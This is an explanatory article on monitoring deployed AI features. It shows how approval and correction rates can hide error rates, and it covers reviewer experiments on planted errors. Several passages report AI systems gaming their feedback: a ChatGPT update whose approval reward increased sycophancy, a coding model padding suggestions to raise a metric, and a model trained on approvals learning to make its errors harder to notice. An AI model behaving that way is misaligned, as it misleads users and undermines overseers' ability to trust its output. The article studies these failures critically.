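# Monitoring deployed AI features: what approval, correction and error signals show, and how they mislead

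## What a deployed AI feature records about its own work

An AI feature is a function inside a product or workflow whose output comes from an AI model. It may draft a reply to an email or propose a command to run on a server, and usually a person decides what happens to the result. Developers test such features before release, but a controlled test cannot reproduce everything that real users will ask, and the same model can give different outputs to the same input. Organisations therefore keep measuring them after release. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), report AI 800-4 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines this monitoring broadly as any type of measurement made once a system is at least partly in operation.

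The people who run a feature seldom know which of its outputs were right, because they lack ground truth, a trustworthy verdict on each output that someone reached independently of the signal being tested. Instead, they count events that the software already records: users' approvals, edits and rejections, low confidence scores, requests blocked by a safety filter, and failed calls to the company that serves the model. These counts are easy to collect and arrive quickly. Each becomes a signal only when divided by a total, and much of the trouble with these signals comes from that total.

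### One request, from arrival to complaint

A company's support staff might answer customers' emails and chats with the help of an AI feature that drafts each reply. A member of staff (the reviewer) then sends the draft unchanged, edits it or discards it. Front, which sells shared-inbox software to support teams, describes a feature with nearly the same design in *Accelerate responses with suggested replies*. Front stopped offering that feature to new customers on 6 October 2026. When a customer writes that a refund has not arrived, seven steps follow, and most of them leave a record.

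1. The request arrives. The system gives it an identifier and logs the time and the channel.
2. A safety filter checks the message and passes it on or stops it. The log holds the verdict and, in a careful system, the rule behind it.
3. The feature sends the message, with instructions and background material, to the model provider. The log holds the duration of the call and either a normal ending or an error.
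4. The system computes a confidence score. Below a set threshold it withholds the draft, and the log holds the score and the omission.
5. The draft appears on the reviewer's screen. The log holds the time and, if the operator stores text, the draft itself.
6. The reviewer sends, edits or deletes the draft, or leaves it alone. The log holds the action and the final text.
7. Days later the customer may complain or reopen the ticket, which is the support system's record of the conversation. Somebody then has to connect that event with the draft that caused it.

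The order of steps varies between products. Front runs its confidence check on the sources, before drafting a reply. The feature writes a draft only if it detects a question and has sufficiently reliable past conversations or help articles to draw on, and if those sources don't contradict each other. Otherwise, the conversation's history shows a "suggested reply skipped" entry.

OpenTelemetry, an open project that standardises how software records its own activity, lists a shared set of fields for model calls in *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, which still has the status "Development". The fields include the type of error, the reason the model stopped writing, the amount of text in and out, and separate entries for the model the feature requested and the model that answered, but none records whether the answer was right. The two model entries are useful when an approval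 rate moves overnight, since a change of model is one of the first things to rule out. The text of the messages is an opt-in field because it is likely to contain personal data. An operator who leaves it off keeps the counts but cannot later read what an approved draft told the customer.

The record of human review is also incomplete. Front's *AI replies hub* describes a review page where administrators can see drafts and sent replies but cannot yet see discarded drafts, which are the clearest sign of disapproval. Front's feature also builds later drafts from past conversations, including the replies that staff send, edited or not. A wrong reply that a reviewer let through can therefore become source material for a later one.

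### The signals as fractions

For the support feature the definitions are these.

| Signal | Numerator | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | Drafts that reviewers sent unchanged | Drafts that appeared on a reviewer's screen |
| Correction rate | Drafts that reviewers edited before sending | Drafts that appeared on a reviewer's screen |
| Rejection rate | Drafts that reviewers discarded | Drafts that appeared on a reviewer's screen |
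| Low-confidence frequency | Drafts with a score below the threshold | All drafts with a score, including those the system withheld |
| Safety-block rate | Requests that ended in a stop by a safety filter or a refusal by the model | All requests |
| Provider-error rate | Failed calls to the model provider | All calls to the model provider |

The change rate is the sum of the correction rate and the rejection rate. It equals one minus the approval rate only if every draft shown to a reviewer gets a decision. Many drafts get none, for example because the reviewer goes home or a colleague settles the matter by telephone. Whether to count these abandoned drafts in the denominator is a matter of convention, and the choice can change the result a lot.

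Suppose that 1,250 requests qualify for a draft in one day. The feature writes 1,000 drafts and withholds 100 of them for low confidence, so 900 reach a screen. Reviewers decide on 750 and abandon 150. They send 600 unchanged, edit 90 and discard 60. The 600 approvals are 80% of the drafts with a decision, 67% of the drafts on screen, 60% of the drafts written and 48% of the requests that qualified. Among the drafts on screen, the change rate is 17%, while one minus the approval rate is 33%; the difference is the abandoned drafts. An operator can also raise the approval rate by setting a higher confidence threshold, which keeps more doubtful drafts from reaching reviewers but doesn't improve the model.

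The provider error rate depends on whether failures are counted per call or per request. If a call fails and the software's retry succeeds, the error rate is 50% per call and zero per request. Both rates are correct, but only the per-request rate describes what the support staff experienced.

Front's glossary separates most of these layers. *Eligible replies* are all replies that met the criteria for a draft, including those where low confidence or conflicting sources prevented one. *Suggested replies (%)* is the share of eligible replies for which the system wrote a draft, and *Suggested replies sent (%)* is the share of those drafts that staff sent. Front's *Suggested replies sent* counts every draft that went out, however heavily the reviewer edited it, so it combines approvals with corrections. A narrower count, *Suggested replies sent with minor edits*, requires the final text to be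 more than 70% similar to the draft, measured by changed characters. Similarity in characters is a poor guide to similarity in meaning, since removing the word "not" from a 300-character reply leaves it almost 99% the same but reverses what it tells the customer.

Other products count use differently. In customer-service software, Microsoft's *Use Copilot analytics report* counts a response as used when somebody copies text from it, which includes a person who copied one sentence but excludes a person who read the answer and typed it in their own words. For its coding assistant, GitHub counts a click on the Copy button as an acceptance but doesn't count copying the same code with Ctrl+C. GitHub also warns that one prompt can generate several outputs, each counted as a suggestion. Sometimes the denominator is hard to obtain. In April 2026, Raida (2026), in *Identifying “AI-eligible” tickets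 in Explore / Copilot reporting*, asked the support platform Zendesk how to find the tickets for which its assistant could have made a suggestion, whether or not it did.

Such choices can greatly change the measured acceptance rate. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025) followed 100 clinicians at a Dutch academic hospital for 16 weeks in 2024. For each patient message, the clinician could start from an AI draft or a blank page. Of 919 replies, 529 (58%) started from the draft. The researchers suspected that some clinicians had opened the draft by mistake and then deleted it, so they also compared the drafts with the replies sent. Only 227 replies had a word match of 10% or more, which is 43% of those that began as drafts and 25% of all replies. Reporting 58% as the rate at which clinicians accepted the AI's text would therefore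 overstate it by more than a factor of two, even if a 10% match counts as acceptance.

When nearly everybody edits, the correction rate is much less useful because it stays near its maximum whether the edits are large or small. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that hospital pilots of AI-drafted replies had low adoption and that nearly all drafts needed edits before sending. Researchers in that field commonly measure edit distance instead, which is the number of changes needed to turn the draft into the final text. It distinguishes a new greeting from a rewritten paragraph but, like the correction rate, doesn't reflect how much a missing "not" matters.

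### Four kinds of failure

Engineers who run large web services have long known that a server can report success when a request has failed. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter of the company's handbook *Site Reliability Engineering*, counts a request as failed if the server returns an error code, reports success but delivers the wrong content, or breaks a stated policy such as a one-second limit on response time. An AI feature needs somewhat finer categories, because its wrong content reads fluently and its filters can block good content.

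No answer means that the call timed out or failed, and the reviewer sees an empty box. A wrong answer contains a factual error, such as saying that refunds take five days when the company's policy allows fifteen. A harmful answer does damage whether or not it is accurate, as when a draft discloses another customer's correct address. A right answer withheld is a good draft that never reaches the customer, for instance because the safety filter blocked a harmless question about a broken kitchen knife.

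| Signal | No answer | Wrong answer | Harmful answer | Right answer withheld | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider errors | Yes | No | No | No, unless the log files refusals as errors | Seconds |
| Safety blocks | Only where the block leaves the box empty | Rarely | Yes, for the harm that the filter catches | Yes, but mixed with justified blocks | Seconds |
| Low-confidence frequency | Only where the system withholds the draft | Yes, if low scores go with errors | Only by accident | Yes, but mixed with justified omissions | Seconds |
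| Approval, correction and rejection | No, since there is no draft to judge | Yes, if the reviewer notices | Yes, if the reviewer notices | Only when a reviewer discards a good draft | Minutes to days |
| Complaints and reopened tickets | Yes, if the customer is left waiting | Yes, if the customer notices and writes again | Yes, if the victim finds out | Rarely, since a person usually answers instead | Days to months, or never |

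The fast signals cover the empty box well, but the table covers wrong answers much less well. Every entry for wrong answers except the confidence score depends on a person noticing the error, and the confidence score is useful only to the extent that it tracks accuracy. A reviewer who approves a draft without reading it leaves the same log entry as one who checked every line. The signal for harmful answers is similarly limited, because the filter counts only the harm it detects.

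The columns also overlap in practice. OpenObserve, which sells monitoring software, lists content-policy rejections in the same error field as timeouts and rate limits (the provider's caps on the number of calls). An operator who records errors this way could mistake a rise in refusals for a problem at the provider and wait for it to pass while the feature turned away customers with ordinary questions.

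### Why ground truth comes late or not at all

In the support example, the customer learns the truth about the refund when day five passes without a payment. The customer may then write again, call, or give up. Even a reopened ticket proves little by itself, since people also reopen tickets to ask something new. An experienced colleague could instead read the conversation and check it against company policy, but that takes perhaps as long as writing the reply, which removes much of the reason for having the feature. When a reviewer rewrites a draft, nobody learns how the customer would have reacted to the original.

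The same problem is more severe in medicine, where more has been written about it. Dolin and colleagues, quoted by Rao and colleagues, write that labels (verdicts on single cases) are often "delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable" after deployment. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review on running machine-learning systems, adds that an AI system's recommendation may itself change the outcome. If an alert leads a doctor to treat a patient early and the patient stays well, the alert looks like a false alarm.

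The literature describes two workarounds. The review describes work by Coombs and colleagues, who had a language model extract diagnoses from radiologists' written reports and compared them with an imaging AI's predictions. Clinical administrators then examined the cases where the two disagreed. These substitute labels are easy to obtain but, as the review points out, can be wrong, so the operator now has two systems to check. The second workaround is to use a limited number of expert labels where they help most. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) suggests borrowing from active learning, which selects the cases where the model's predictions are most uncertain, since models often perform badly on them. This should find deterioration sooner, but because the sample leans towards hard cases, it will not give the feature's overall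 error rate without further correction.

### What practitioners told NIST

NIST AI 800-4 offers the broadest collection of testimony about these difficulties, though it is hard to establish how widespread they are. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three online workshops in April and May 2025: one for 33 federal experts, one for 26 outside experts, and one with 157 attendees. (The report gives the total as over 250, but these figures add up to 216.) Its staff also reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the workshop remarks into six categories of monitoring, and the staff applied the same categories to excerpts from the papers.

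Functionality monitoring checks whether the system still works as intended, and operational monitoring checks whether the service stays up. Human-factors monitoring covers how people and the system interact. The other three categories are security, compliance with laws and rules, and large-scale impacts on society. In the support example, provider errors are operational, wrong answers are functional, and approvals and edits fall under human factors.

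Human factors took up a larger share of the remarks at the workshops than of the literature, and the participants and papers raised a wider range of problems in that category than in any other. Rao and colleagues write that this "could signal" that the area is relatively underexplored. They are right to be cautious, because NIST invited the participants to the two smaller workshops, its own experts chose the papers from which the literature search began, and a count of remarks measures what people wanted to talk about. Still, practitioners seem to worry about the human signals more than researchers have written about them.

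One participant asked whether anybody had established performance baselines, and others wanted thresholds for how far a measure may drift from its baseline before someone has to act. Baselines matter for the fractions above because an approval rate of 80% could be a recovery or a decline. To tell which, a reader needs a figure from the feature's first weeks and a record of how the operator computed it. Participants also named Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. In support work, for example, Front's *New Autopilot, Copilot, and Smart QA reporting improvements* (2026) advertises a table of AI use by individual team member, which managers can use to spot "adoption gaps and coaching opportunities". Staff who know their manager sees the table have a reason to send drafts they would otherwise have discarded.

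Asking people directly does not solve the problem. One participant warned that people are likely to ignore automated requests for feedback, such as pop-up surveys, or to answer only if they are unhappy. In the support example, a customer who received a confident, friendly but wrong refund date is content on the day of the survey because they don't yet know the date is wrong.

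## Why the same approval rate can hide very different error rates

The support team from the refund example might decide on 10,000 drafts a week and see its approval rate rise from 94.5% to 98.6%. The feature may have improved, or the staff may have stopped reading the drafts. Nobody can tell which from the approval rate alone, although the harm differs between the two cases.

### The change rate in four quantities

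Before a reviewer corrects or rejects a draft, they normally read it and find something to change. Four quantities describe this process.

- e is the error rate, the share of drafts that are wrong.
- r is the share of drafts that reviewers actually read.
- d is the chance that a reviewer who reads a wrong draft catches the error.
- f is the chance that a reviewer who reads a correct draft changes it anyway.

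Of the drafts that reviewers read, a share e is wrong, and reviewers change a fraction d of those. The remaining share, 1 − e, is correct, and reviewers change a fraction f of those. Since reviewers read only a share r of all drafts, the change rate c is:

c = r[e·d + (1 − e)·f]

If every draft gets a decision, the approval rate is 1 − c. The detection rate is r·d, because a reviewer must read a wrong draft and notice the error to catch it. The share of all drafts with a missed error is therefore e(1 − r·d).

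For illustration, let d be 0.75 and f be 0.01. Real values can come only from tests with known errors. In week A, 800 of the 10,000 drafts are wrong and reviewers read 80% of all drafts. They read 640 wrong drafts and catch 480 of the errors. They also read 7,360 correct drafts and change about 74. The log contains 554 changes, which gives an approval rate of 94.5%. Customers receive 320 wrong replies. Reviewers never opened half of these, and they read the other half without noticing the error.

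In week B the model is no better, but reviewers now read only 20% of the drafts. In week C reviewers read 80% again, and a better model is wrong only 1% of the time.

| | Week A | Week B | Week C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate (e) | 8% | 8% | 1% |
| Share of drafts read (r) | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Errors caught | 480 | 120 | 60 |
| Correct drafts changed | 74 | 18 | 79 |
| All changes | 554 | 138 | 139 |
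| Approval rate | 94.5% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Missed errors | 320 | 680 | 40 |

From week A to week B, the approval rate rises by four points while missed errors more than double. The number of approvals in weeks B and C differs by only one in 10,000 drafts, far less than chance variation, yet customers receive 17 times as many wrong replies in week B as in week C.

In week B, 87% of the changed drafts contained a real error, compared with 43% in week C, when reviewers mostly changed drafts that were already correct. Someone who read all the changed drafts could therefore suspect that the two weeks were different. Reading them would not distinguish week A from week B, because the share with real errors doesn't depend on how much reviewers read and is 87% in both weeks.

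### One observation and four unknowns

The operator observes only c, and many combinations of e, r, d and f can produce it. With d and f as above, an approval rate of 98.6% also fits an error rate of 0.5% with reviewers who read every draft, which leaves 13 missed errors. It also fits an error rate of 20% with reviewers who read 9% of the drafts, which leaves about 1,870. If reviewers instead open 80% of the drafts but skim them and catch only a tenth of the errors they read, the same approval rate fits an error rate of 8%, with 736 errors missed. If the operator assumes nothing about the reviewers, 138 changes are compatible with any error rate from zero to 100%.

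Epidemiologists have the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, review the standard solution, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. The share of positive tests equals the test's sensitivity times the prevalence of the disease, plus its false-positive rate times the share of healthy people. For an AI feature, a wrong draft corresponds to a case of disease and a reviewer's change to a positive test. The sensitivity is then r·d and the false-positive rate is r·f. Solving for the error rate gives:

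e = (c − r·f) / (r·d − r·f)

With week A's values, this returns the correct 8%. But an operator who didn't know the staff had stopped reading, and applied week A's values to week B's count, would get an error rate of about 1%, the same as week C's.

The correction can be large even in a well-run study. In an example from Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant participants in an East African survey, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. In a separate validation study, the test's sensitivity was 94.1% and its specificity (the share of uninfected people who test negative) was 96.9%. The corrected prevalence was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The standard error is larger than the estimate mainly because the specificity figure came from only 32 uninfected people.

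Edwards and colleagues also stress that estimates of sensitivity and specificity must carry over to the population under study. That is reasonable to expect of a blood test, but less so of reviewers, who may read a smaller share of drafts in a busy week. The formula also fails when d equals f, because the change rate contains no information about errors if reviewers are equally likely to change wrong and correct drafts. The observed rate still rules out some combinations. For example, if reviewers read 80% of all drafts and change 1.38% of all drafts, f cannot be above 1.7%, as long as a reader is at least as likely to change a wrong draft as a correct one.

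### When the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that reviewers are as likely to read a wrong draft as a correct one. In practice, they may read whatever looks odd. If week B's reviewers still read 20% of all drafts but half of the wrong ones, they would miss 500 errors instead of 680, and the approval rate would be 96.8%. If the wrong drafts looked routine and reviewers read only a tenth of them, they would miss 740 errors, and the approval rate would be 99.2%. Errors that don't attract attention therefore raise both the approval rate and the harm.

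How much people check a feature's output may also depend on the error rate, since someone who believes the feature is usually right has less reason to check. Lijo (2026) models this choice in *Counting the Bandages*. The chance of finding a defect within V minutes is 1 − exp(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find a defect that is there. Repairing a defect found during checking takes some minutes, and dealing with a missed one later takes many more. To minimise total expected time, a worker checks until the chance that the draft still contains an undetected defect falls to κ divided by the difference between those two times. If κ is 5 minutes, a repair takes 10 minutes and a missed defect takes 600, this threshold is about 0.85%. If the error rate is already below the threshold, the worker doesn't check at all.

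Under these assumptions, a worker who knows the true error rate lets through about 85 wrong drafts in 10,000, whether the model is wrong 8% or 2% of the time. Ignoring needless edits, the approval rate would be 92.8% for the 8% model and 98.8% for the 2% model, so different approval rates can go with the same harm. If the worker instead believes the 8% model is wrong only 0.8% of the time, checking no longer seems worthwhile, so the worker approves 100% of the drafts, including all 800 wrong ones.

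The constant number of missed errors depends on the particular detection curve, but Lijo proves that for any curve, excessive trust never increases checking or reduces missed errors. He also tested the prediction with an AI reviewer that checked AI-written briefs against company filings. When he told the reviewer that the drafting model's error rate was a tenth of its true value, the reviewer checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures in each brief. It missed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. The test supports the logic of Lijo's model but is not direct evidence about people.

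A single value of d is another simplification. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal AI, distinguishes errors of commission, such as an invented citation, from errors of omission, such as a missing controlling precedent. A reader can check an invented citation against a legal database, but finding a missing precedent requires redoing the research because nothing in the text points to it. In the support example, a draft might explain the refund policy correctly but omit that the customer has to return the item first. If half of week A's errors were omissions and readers caught 5% of those, missed errors would rise from 320 to 544 and the approval rate from 94.5% to 96.7%. A new model that made fewer false statements but left out more could therefore look like an improvement.

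The formula also counts every unread draft as approved. This is plausible where sending is the easiest action, but in some products dismissing an output is just as easy. *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025) describes a plugin that suggests code as programmers type. In pilot studies, rejections within 0.3 seconds were consistently blind dismissals. If week B's reviewers discarded 5% of the drafts they didn't read, the log would contain 538 changes and the approval rate would be 94.6%. Week B would then look almost the same as week A, although 648 errors would still go out.

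Finally, the count of missed errors equals the number of wrong replies customers receive only if reviewers repair every error they catch. A reviewer may notice that a refund date is wrong and replace it with another wrong date. If one correction in ten fails like this, customers in week A receive 368 wrong replies instead of 320, and the approval rate stays the same.

### Approved drafts without a verdict

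To measure the detection rate, an operator needs drafts that have been reliably judged right or wrong, and the easiest ones to find are those that a reviewer changed. A supervisor may look through the rejected drafts every week to see what went wrong, but few people look through the approved ones. Medical researchers call the resulting distortion partial verification bias, which arises when a test's result influences who gets the definitive examination that would confirm or refute it.

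Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate this problem with an invented cancer screening programme. Of 500 patients, 100 have an abnormal scan. Doctors biopsy 75 of these and find cancer in 50. They also biopsy 40 of the 400 patients with a normal scan and find cancer in 5. Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But if the biopsied patients in each group are typical of that group, about 67 of the 100 patients with an abnormal scan have cancer, as do about 50 of the 400 with a normal scan. The scan therefore detected about 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%.

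Begg and Greenes proposed this correction in 1983. It makes an even larger difference in week B. An expert who examines all 138 changed drafts finds 120 real errors, and a random sample of 100 approved drafts would contain about 7 more errors. Pooling these verdicts would suggest that reviewers had caught 120 of 127 errors, or 94%. Scaling the 7 errors up to all 9,862 approved drafts gives about 690 missed errors and the correct detection rate of 15%.

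When the sample contains few missed errors, one more or fewer can change the corrected rate a lot. In the screening example, Cronin and Vickers show that the corrected sensitivity rises from 77% to 87% if the number of cancers among the 40 biopsies falls from two to one, and to 100% if it falls to zero. They found a published study of a cervical cancer test whose corrected sensitivity was 100% because the sample contained no missed cases; one missed case would have lowered it to 70%. In week C, only 0.4% of the accurate feature's approved drafts are wrong, so about two in three random samples of 100 would contain no errors. Those samples would give a corrected detection rate of 100%, although the true rate is 60%.

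The correction assumes that the decision to verify depends only on the test result and is otherwise random, as de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues explain in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2011). If so, the share of true cases among the positive results is unbiased even without correction, which is why a supervisor who reads only changed drafts can learn something reliable about them. If other information influences the decision, the correction can fail, and the failure cannot be detected from the data because they lack that information. A supervisor who opens approved drafts only after a complaint violates the assumption, since complaints are more common when something has gone wrong.

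Many operators also treat an approved draft as correct if no complaint arrives. Approved drafts then get a much weaker check than changed drafts, which an expert has judged. De Groot and colleagues describe the same practice in a study of a simple test for ruling out elbow fractures. The researchers planned X-rays for patients with a positive result and a telephone call after 7 to 10 days for the rest, but 181 patients with a negative result also had an X-ray. Using these patients, de Groot and colleagues calculated that a negative result was less reliable than the study had reported and fell short of the desired 97%.

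### Changed drafts without an outcome

Approved drafts reach customers and have consequences, but no one has recorded whether the drafts were correct. When a reviewer changes a draft, the edit records a judgment of the original, but the original has no consequences to examine because the customer never sees it.

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, analysed this gap in bail decisions. The court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases them. An algorithm might recommend releasing someone whom the judge jailed, but there is no record of what that person would have done. The judges' decisions determine which outcomes are observed, so those outcomes are not a random sample. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls the same problem at a company that made small loans.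 The repayment record showed who was right when the AI would have refused a loan that an officer had granted, but there was no such record when the AI would have granted a loan that an officer had refused.

For an AI feature, this matters most when the operator considers removing the reviewers. In week A, 320 of the 9,446 approved drafts (3.4%) were wrong. Even with a perfect record of what happened to every customer, a manager might conclude that the feature is wrong 3.4% of the time and can send its drafts automatically. But 3.4% is the error rate of the model and its reviewers together. Without review, 8% of the replies would be wrong.

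Giving more weight to approved drafts that resemble the changed ones only partly corrects this. Reviewers act on things that the log doesn't contain, such as a phone call with the customer an hour earlier, so two drafts that look alike in the data may have differed in ways that mattered. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that reweighting also requires every kind of case to have some chance of appearing in the observed data, but people reject some kinds so consistently that they never appear. This would happen to drafts that quote another customer's address if every reviewer who saw one deleted it. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives exact estimates only under assumptions of this sort, and otherwise gives a range of possible values.

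Lakkaraju and colleagues offered a method called contraction, which relies on some decision-makers being more lenient than others. A lenient judge releases more people, which leaves more outcomes to compare with the algorithm's predictions. D'Amour discusses newer work by Ben-Michael and colleagues that derives the range directly. The lower end is the result if every unobserved case would have turned out well, and the upper end is the result if every one would have turned out badly.

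If every wrong reply eventually comes to light, the same logic puts week A's error rate without review between 3.2% and 8.7%. Week B's range is narrower, from 6.8% to 8.2%, because reviewers changed so few drafts. For a feature with an approval rate near 99%, little information is lost to selective labels, and the lack of verdicts on approved drafts is by far the bigger problem. If reviewers changed half of all drafts, the range would be 50 points wide.

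### Case mix, style edits and targets

The approval rate can also change when the model's quality and the reviewers' attention stay the same, most simply because the mix of cases changes. Suppose reviewers approve 98% of drafts on easy questions and 87% on hard ones. In a month with 600 easy and 400 hard questions, they approve 936 of 1,000 drafts, or 93.6%. The next month the model gets worse, and approval falls to 97% for easy questions and 85% for hard ones. But a sales campaign has brought in many simple questions about delivery, so there are now 900 easy questions and 100 hard ones. Reviewers approve 958 drafts, and the overall rate rises to 95.8%.

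Separate rates for easy and hard questions reveal the decline, but they don't make the two groups comparable, because d and f may differ between them. *From Alarms to Probabilities*, a study of faults in industrial machinery, applied the Rogan–Gladen formula to human reviewers who checked alarms. It set the reviewers' false-positive rate at 5% to 10% for groups of alarms with clear sounds and at 15% to 30% for a group with many borderline sounds. It used the higher range because reviewers had wrongly flagged 57.9% of the normal cases in a blind test on the hardest material. A single correction for all alarms would have been wrong for both kinds of group.

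Style edits can also make the approval rate misleading. If a team leader asks the support staff to add a personal greeting to some replies, f might rise from 1% to 10%. Week C, with its accurate model and attentive reviewers, would then have 852 changes, only 60 of which would concern a real error. Its approval rate would be 91.5%, the lowest of the three weeks, although it has by far the fewest missed errors. Conversely, if a model learns the preferred greeting, its approval rate will rise even if it is no better at stating the refund policy.

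People also disagree about what an error is, so excluding greetings from the count isn't enough. *One note in three* (2026) examined three AI scribes, which write a doctor's notes from the conversation with a patient. The share of notes with a flagged error went from 28% to 97% when only the review standard changed. A correction rate also depends on a review standard, but each reviewer applies their own and nobody writes it down.

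Goodhart's law, which participants in NIST's workshops mentioned, applies once managers set a target for the approval rate. If the team in week A has to reach 97% approval, it can wait for a better model with an error rate of about 3.7%. If it still read 80% of the drafts, about 150 errors would go out. The team can also reach 97% with the current model by reading only 43% of the drafts, which raises missed errors from 320 to 540. Reading less takes no effort and works the same day, so the target gives the team a reason to read less.

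Training the model on approvals can have a similar effect, because the model may learn to write what reviewers accept. If its errors become harder to notice and d falls from 0.75 to 0.5, week A's approval rate rises to 96.1% and missed errors rise to 480. In a related case, OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT in April 2025 and added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*, a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, so the ratings were informative. But the company believed that the new reward and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear).

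A better metric helps, but developers can over-optimise it too. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company originally optimised its coding assistant, Copilot, for the highest possible acceptance rate. It later realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions, and began to count the characters that programmers accepted and then kept in their code. An early version of the newer model then over-optimised for length and filled its suggestions with unnecessary comments. GitHub now monitors several metrics together, which makes it harder for a model to improve one at the expense of the rest.

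### When a change in the rate is informative

The approval rate can still help detect a change in the error rate. If r, d and f stay the same, the change rate moves by r(d − f) points for every additional point of error. With week A's reviewers, this factor is 0.59. If a faulty update raised the error rate from 8% to 18%, the number of changes would jump from 554 to about 1,150. Chance alone rarely moves that number by more than 50 in a week, so the operator could see that something had happened without knowing e, r, d or f.

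The same update is harder to detect where people read less. With week B's reviewers, the factor is only 0.15, and the number of changes rises from 138 to 286. That rise is still obvious among 10,000 drafts, but a small team with 200 drafts a week would see about 3 changes become about 6, which could easily be chance. If its reviewers read as much as those in week A, the number would rise from 11 to 23.

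Sudden changes are more informative than gradual ones, because a model, a prompt or a collection of help articles can change overnight, whereas reading habits probably change more slowly. A jump on the day the log first records a new model version is good evidence that the new version matters. A slow rise in approval over six months is weak evidence of anything, because growing trust, easier cases and a better model would all produce it. A sudden rise in the change rate is also easier to interpret than a sudden fall, since the rate can fall simply because reviewers are doing less. Extra corrections take time, and reviewers seldom make them without a reason, though the reason may be a new rule about greetings.

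Comparing approval rates over time is valid only if the reviewers, the cases and the interface have stayed the same. A new reviewer, a holiday season or a change in workload can move the rate. A small change to the interface can too, as *Think Before You Accept* (2026) found in an experiment with students who received eight writing suggestions of mixed quality from a language model. When the students had to justify their decisions in writing, they accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions instead of 65%, while their acceptance of sound suggestions did not change significantly. An operator who added such a text box on the day of a model update could not tell which change had moved the approval rate.

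If the software assigns questions to staff at random, all reviewers see roughly the same error rate, so large differences in their approval rates must come from how they review. Someone who changes 14 drafts in 1,000 while colleagues change 55 may be reading only a quarter as many, skimming, or leaving correct drafts as they are instead of rewording them. The operator can't tell which from the rate alone, but has good reason to check the drafts that reviewer approved.

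## Experiments on whether people who approve have checked

An operator who goes back over approved drafts has to work out which ones were wrong. Experimenters already know, because they planted the errors or chose cases with a confirmed answer, so they can measure the detection rate directly by counting the wrong outputs that people approved. However, the setting is artificial, and each of these experiments differs from ordinary work in ways that could raise or lower the result.

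### One dangerous command among ordinary prompts

The largest of the experiments concerns Claude Code, a programming assistant from the AI company Anthropic. In its manual mode, the assistant asks for permission before running commands on the user's computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test with 1,053 professional testers, whom a research vendor hired for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed.

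Of the 1,053 testers, 143 stopped the command, a detection rate of 13.6%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. The experiment can't show how many testers read the prompt, but if the commands were as obvious as Anthropic describes, most testers who didn't stop them probably hadn't read it.

Anthropic also ran the commands through auto mode, in which an AI classifier decides on each action in the user's place. Auto mode blocked 89% of them (937). Anthropic reports that a tester had approved 800 of those, and that testers stopped 6 commands that auto mode allowed.

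| | Tester stopped the command | Tester approved the command |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 |

Testers stopped about 15% of the dangerous commands that auto mode also blocked, but only 6 (5%) of the 116 that it missed. At their overall rate, they would have stopped about 16 of those 116. The count is small, but it suggests that people and auto mode tend to overlook the same commands. If these testers had reviewed the commands that auto mode let through, the share of dangerous commands stopped would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%.

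Anthropic had an interest in this result, as it published the figures in the announcement that made auto mode the default for many of its customers. The comparison is also incomplete, because Anthropic doesn't report the share of harmless commands that each side stopped in the experiment. A check that blocked every command would score 100%, so a fair comparison needs that figure too. The testers' own 13.6% is a plain count that the vendor recorded, and it doesn't depend on the comparison.

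It is harder to judge whether the figure applies to programmers at work. The testers were not in their own codebases and had nothing to lose if a command deleted something, which probably made them more careless. They also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic's customers approve 97% of permission prompts in ordinary use, but most of those prompts are probably harmless, so that rate doesn't show whether the testers' figure applies to them.

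Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session stopped it about 17% of the time, while those who had already answered 50 or more prompts stopped it about 5% of the time. Each tester saw only one planted command, so these figures compare different people. Someone who clicks quickly gets through more prompts and may have been careless from the start. Unless the timing of the planted command was random and independent of the tester's pace, some of the decline could come from this difference between testers rather than from fading attention.

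### Faulty drafts in a doctor's inbox

Biro and colleagues ran a test much closer to the support example, in which doctors used AI drafts to answer patients' messages. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises the study, which appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area each reviewed drafts for 18 messages, and four of the drafts contained an error. At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed the error in each faulty draft. On average, a physician missed two thirds of the errors, and only one physician corrected all four.

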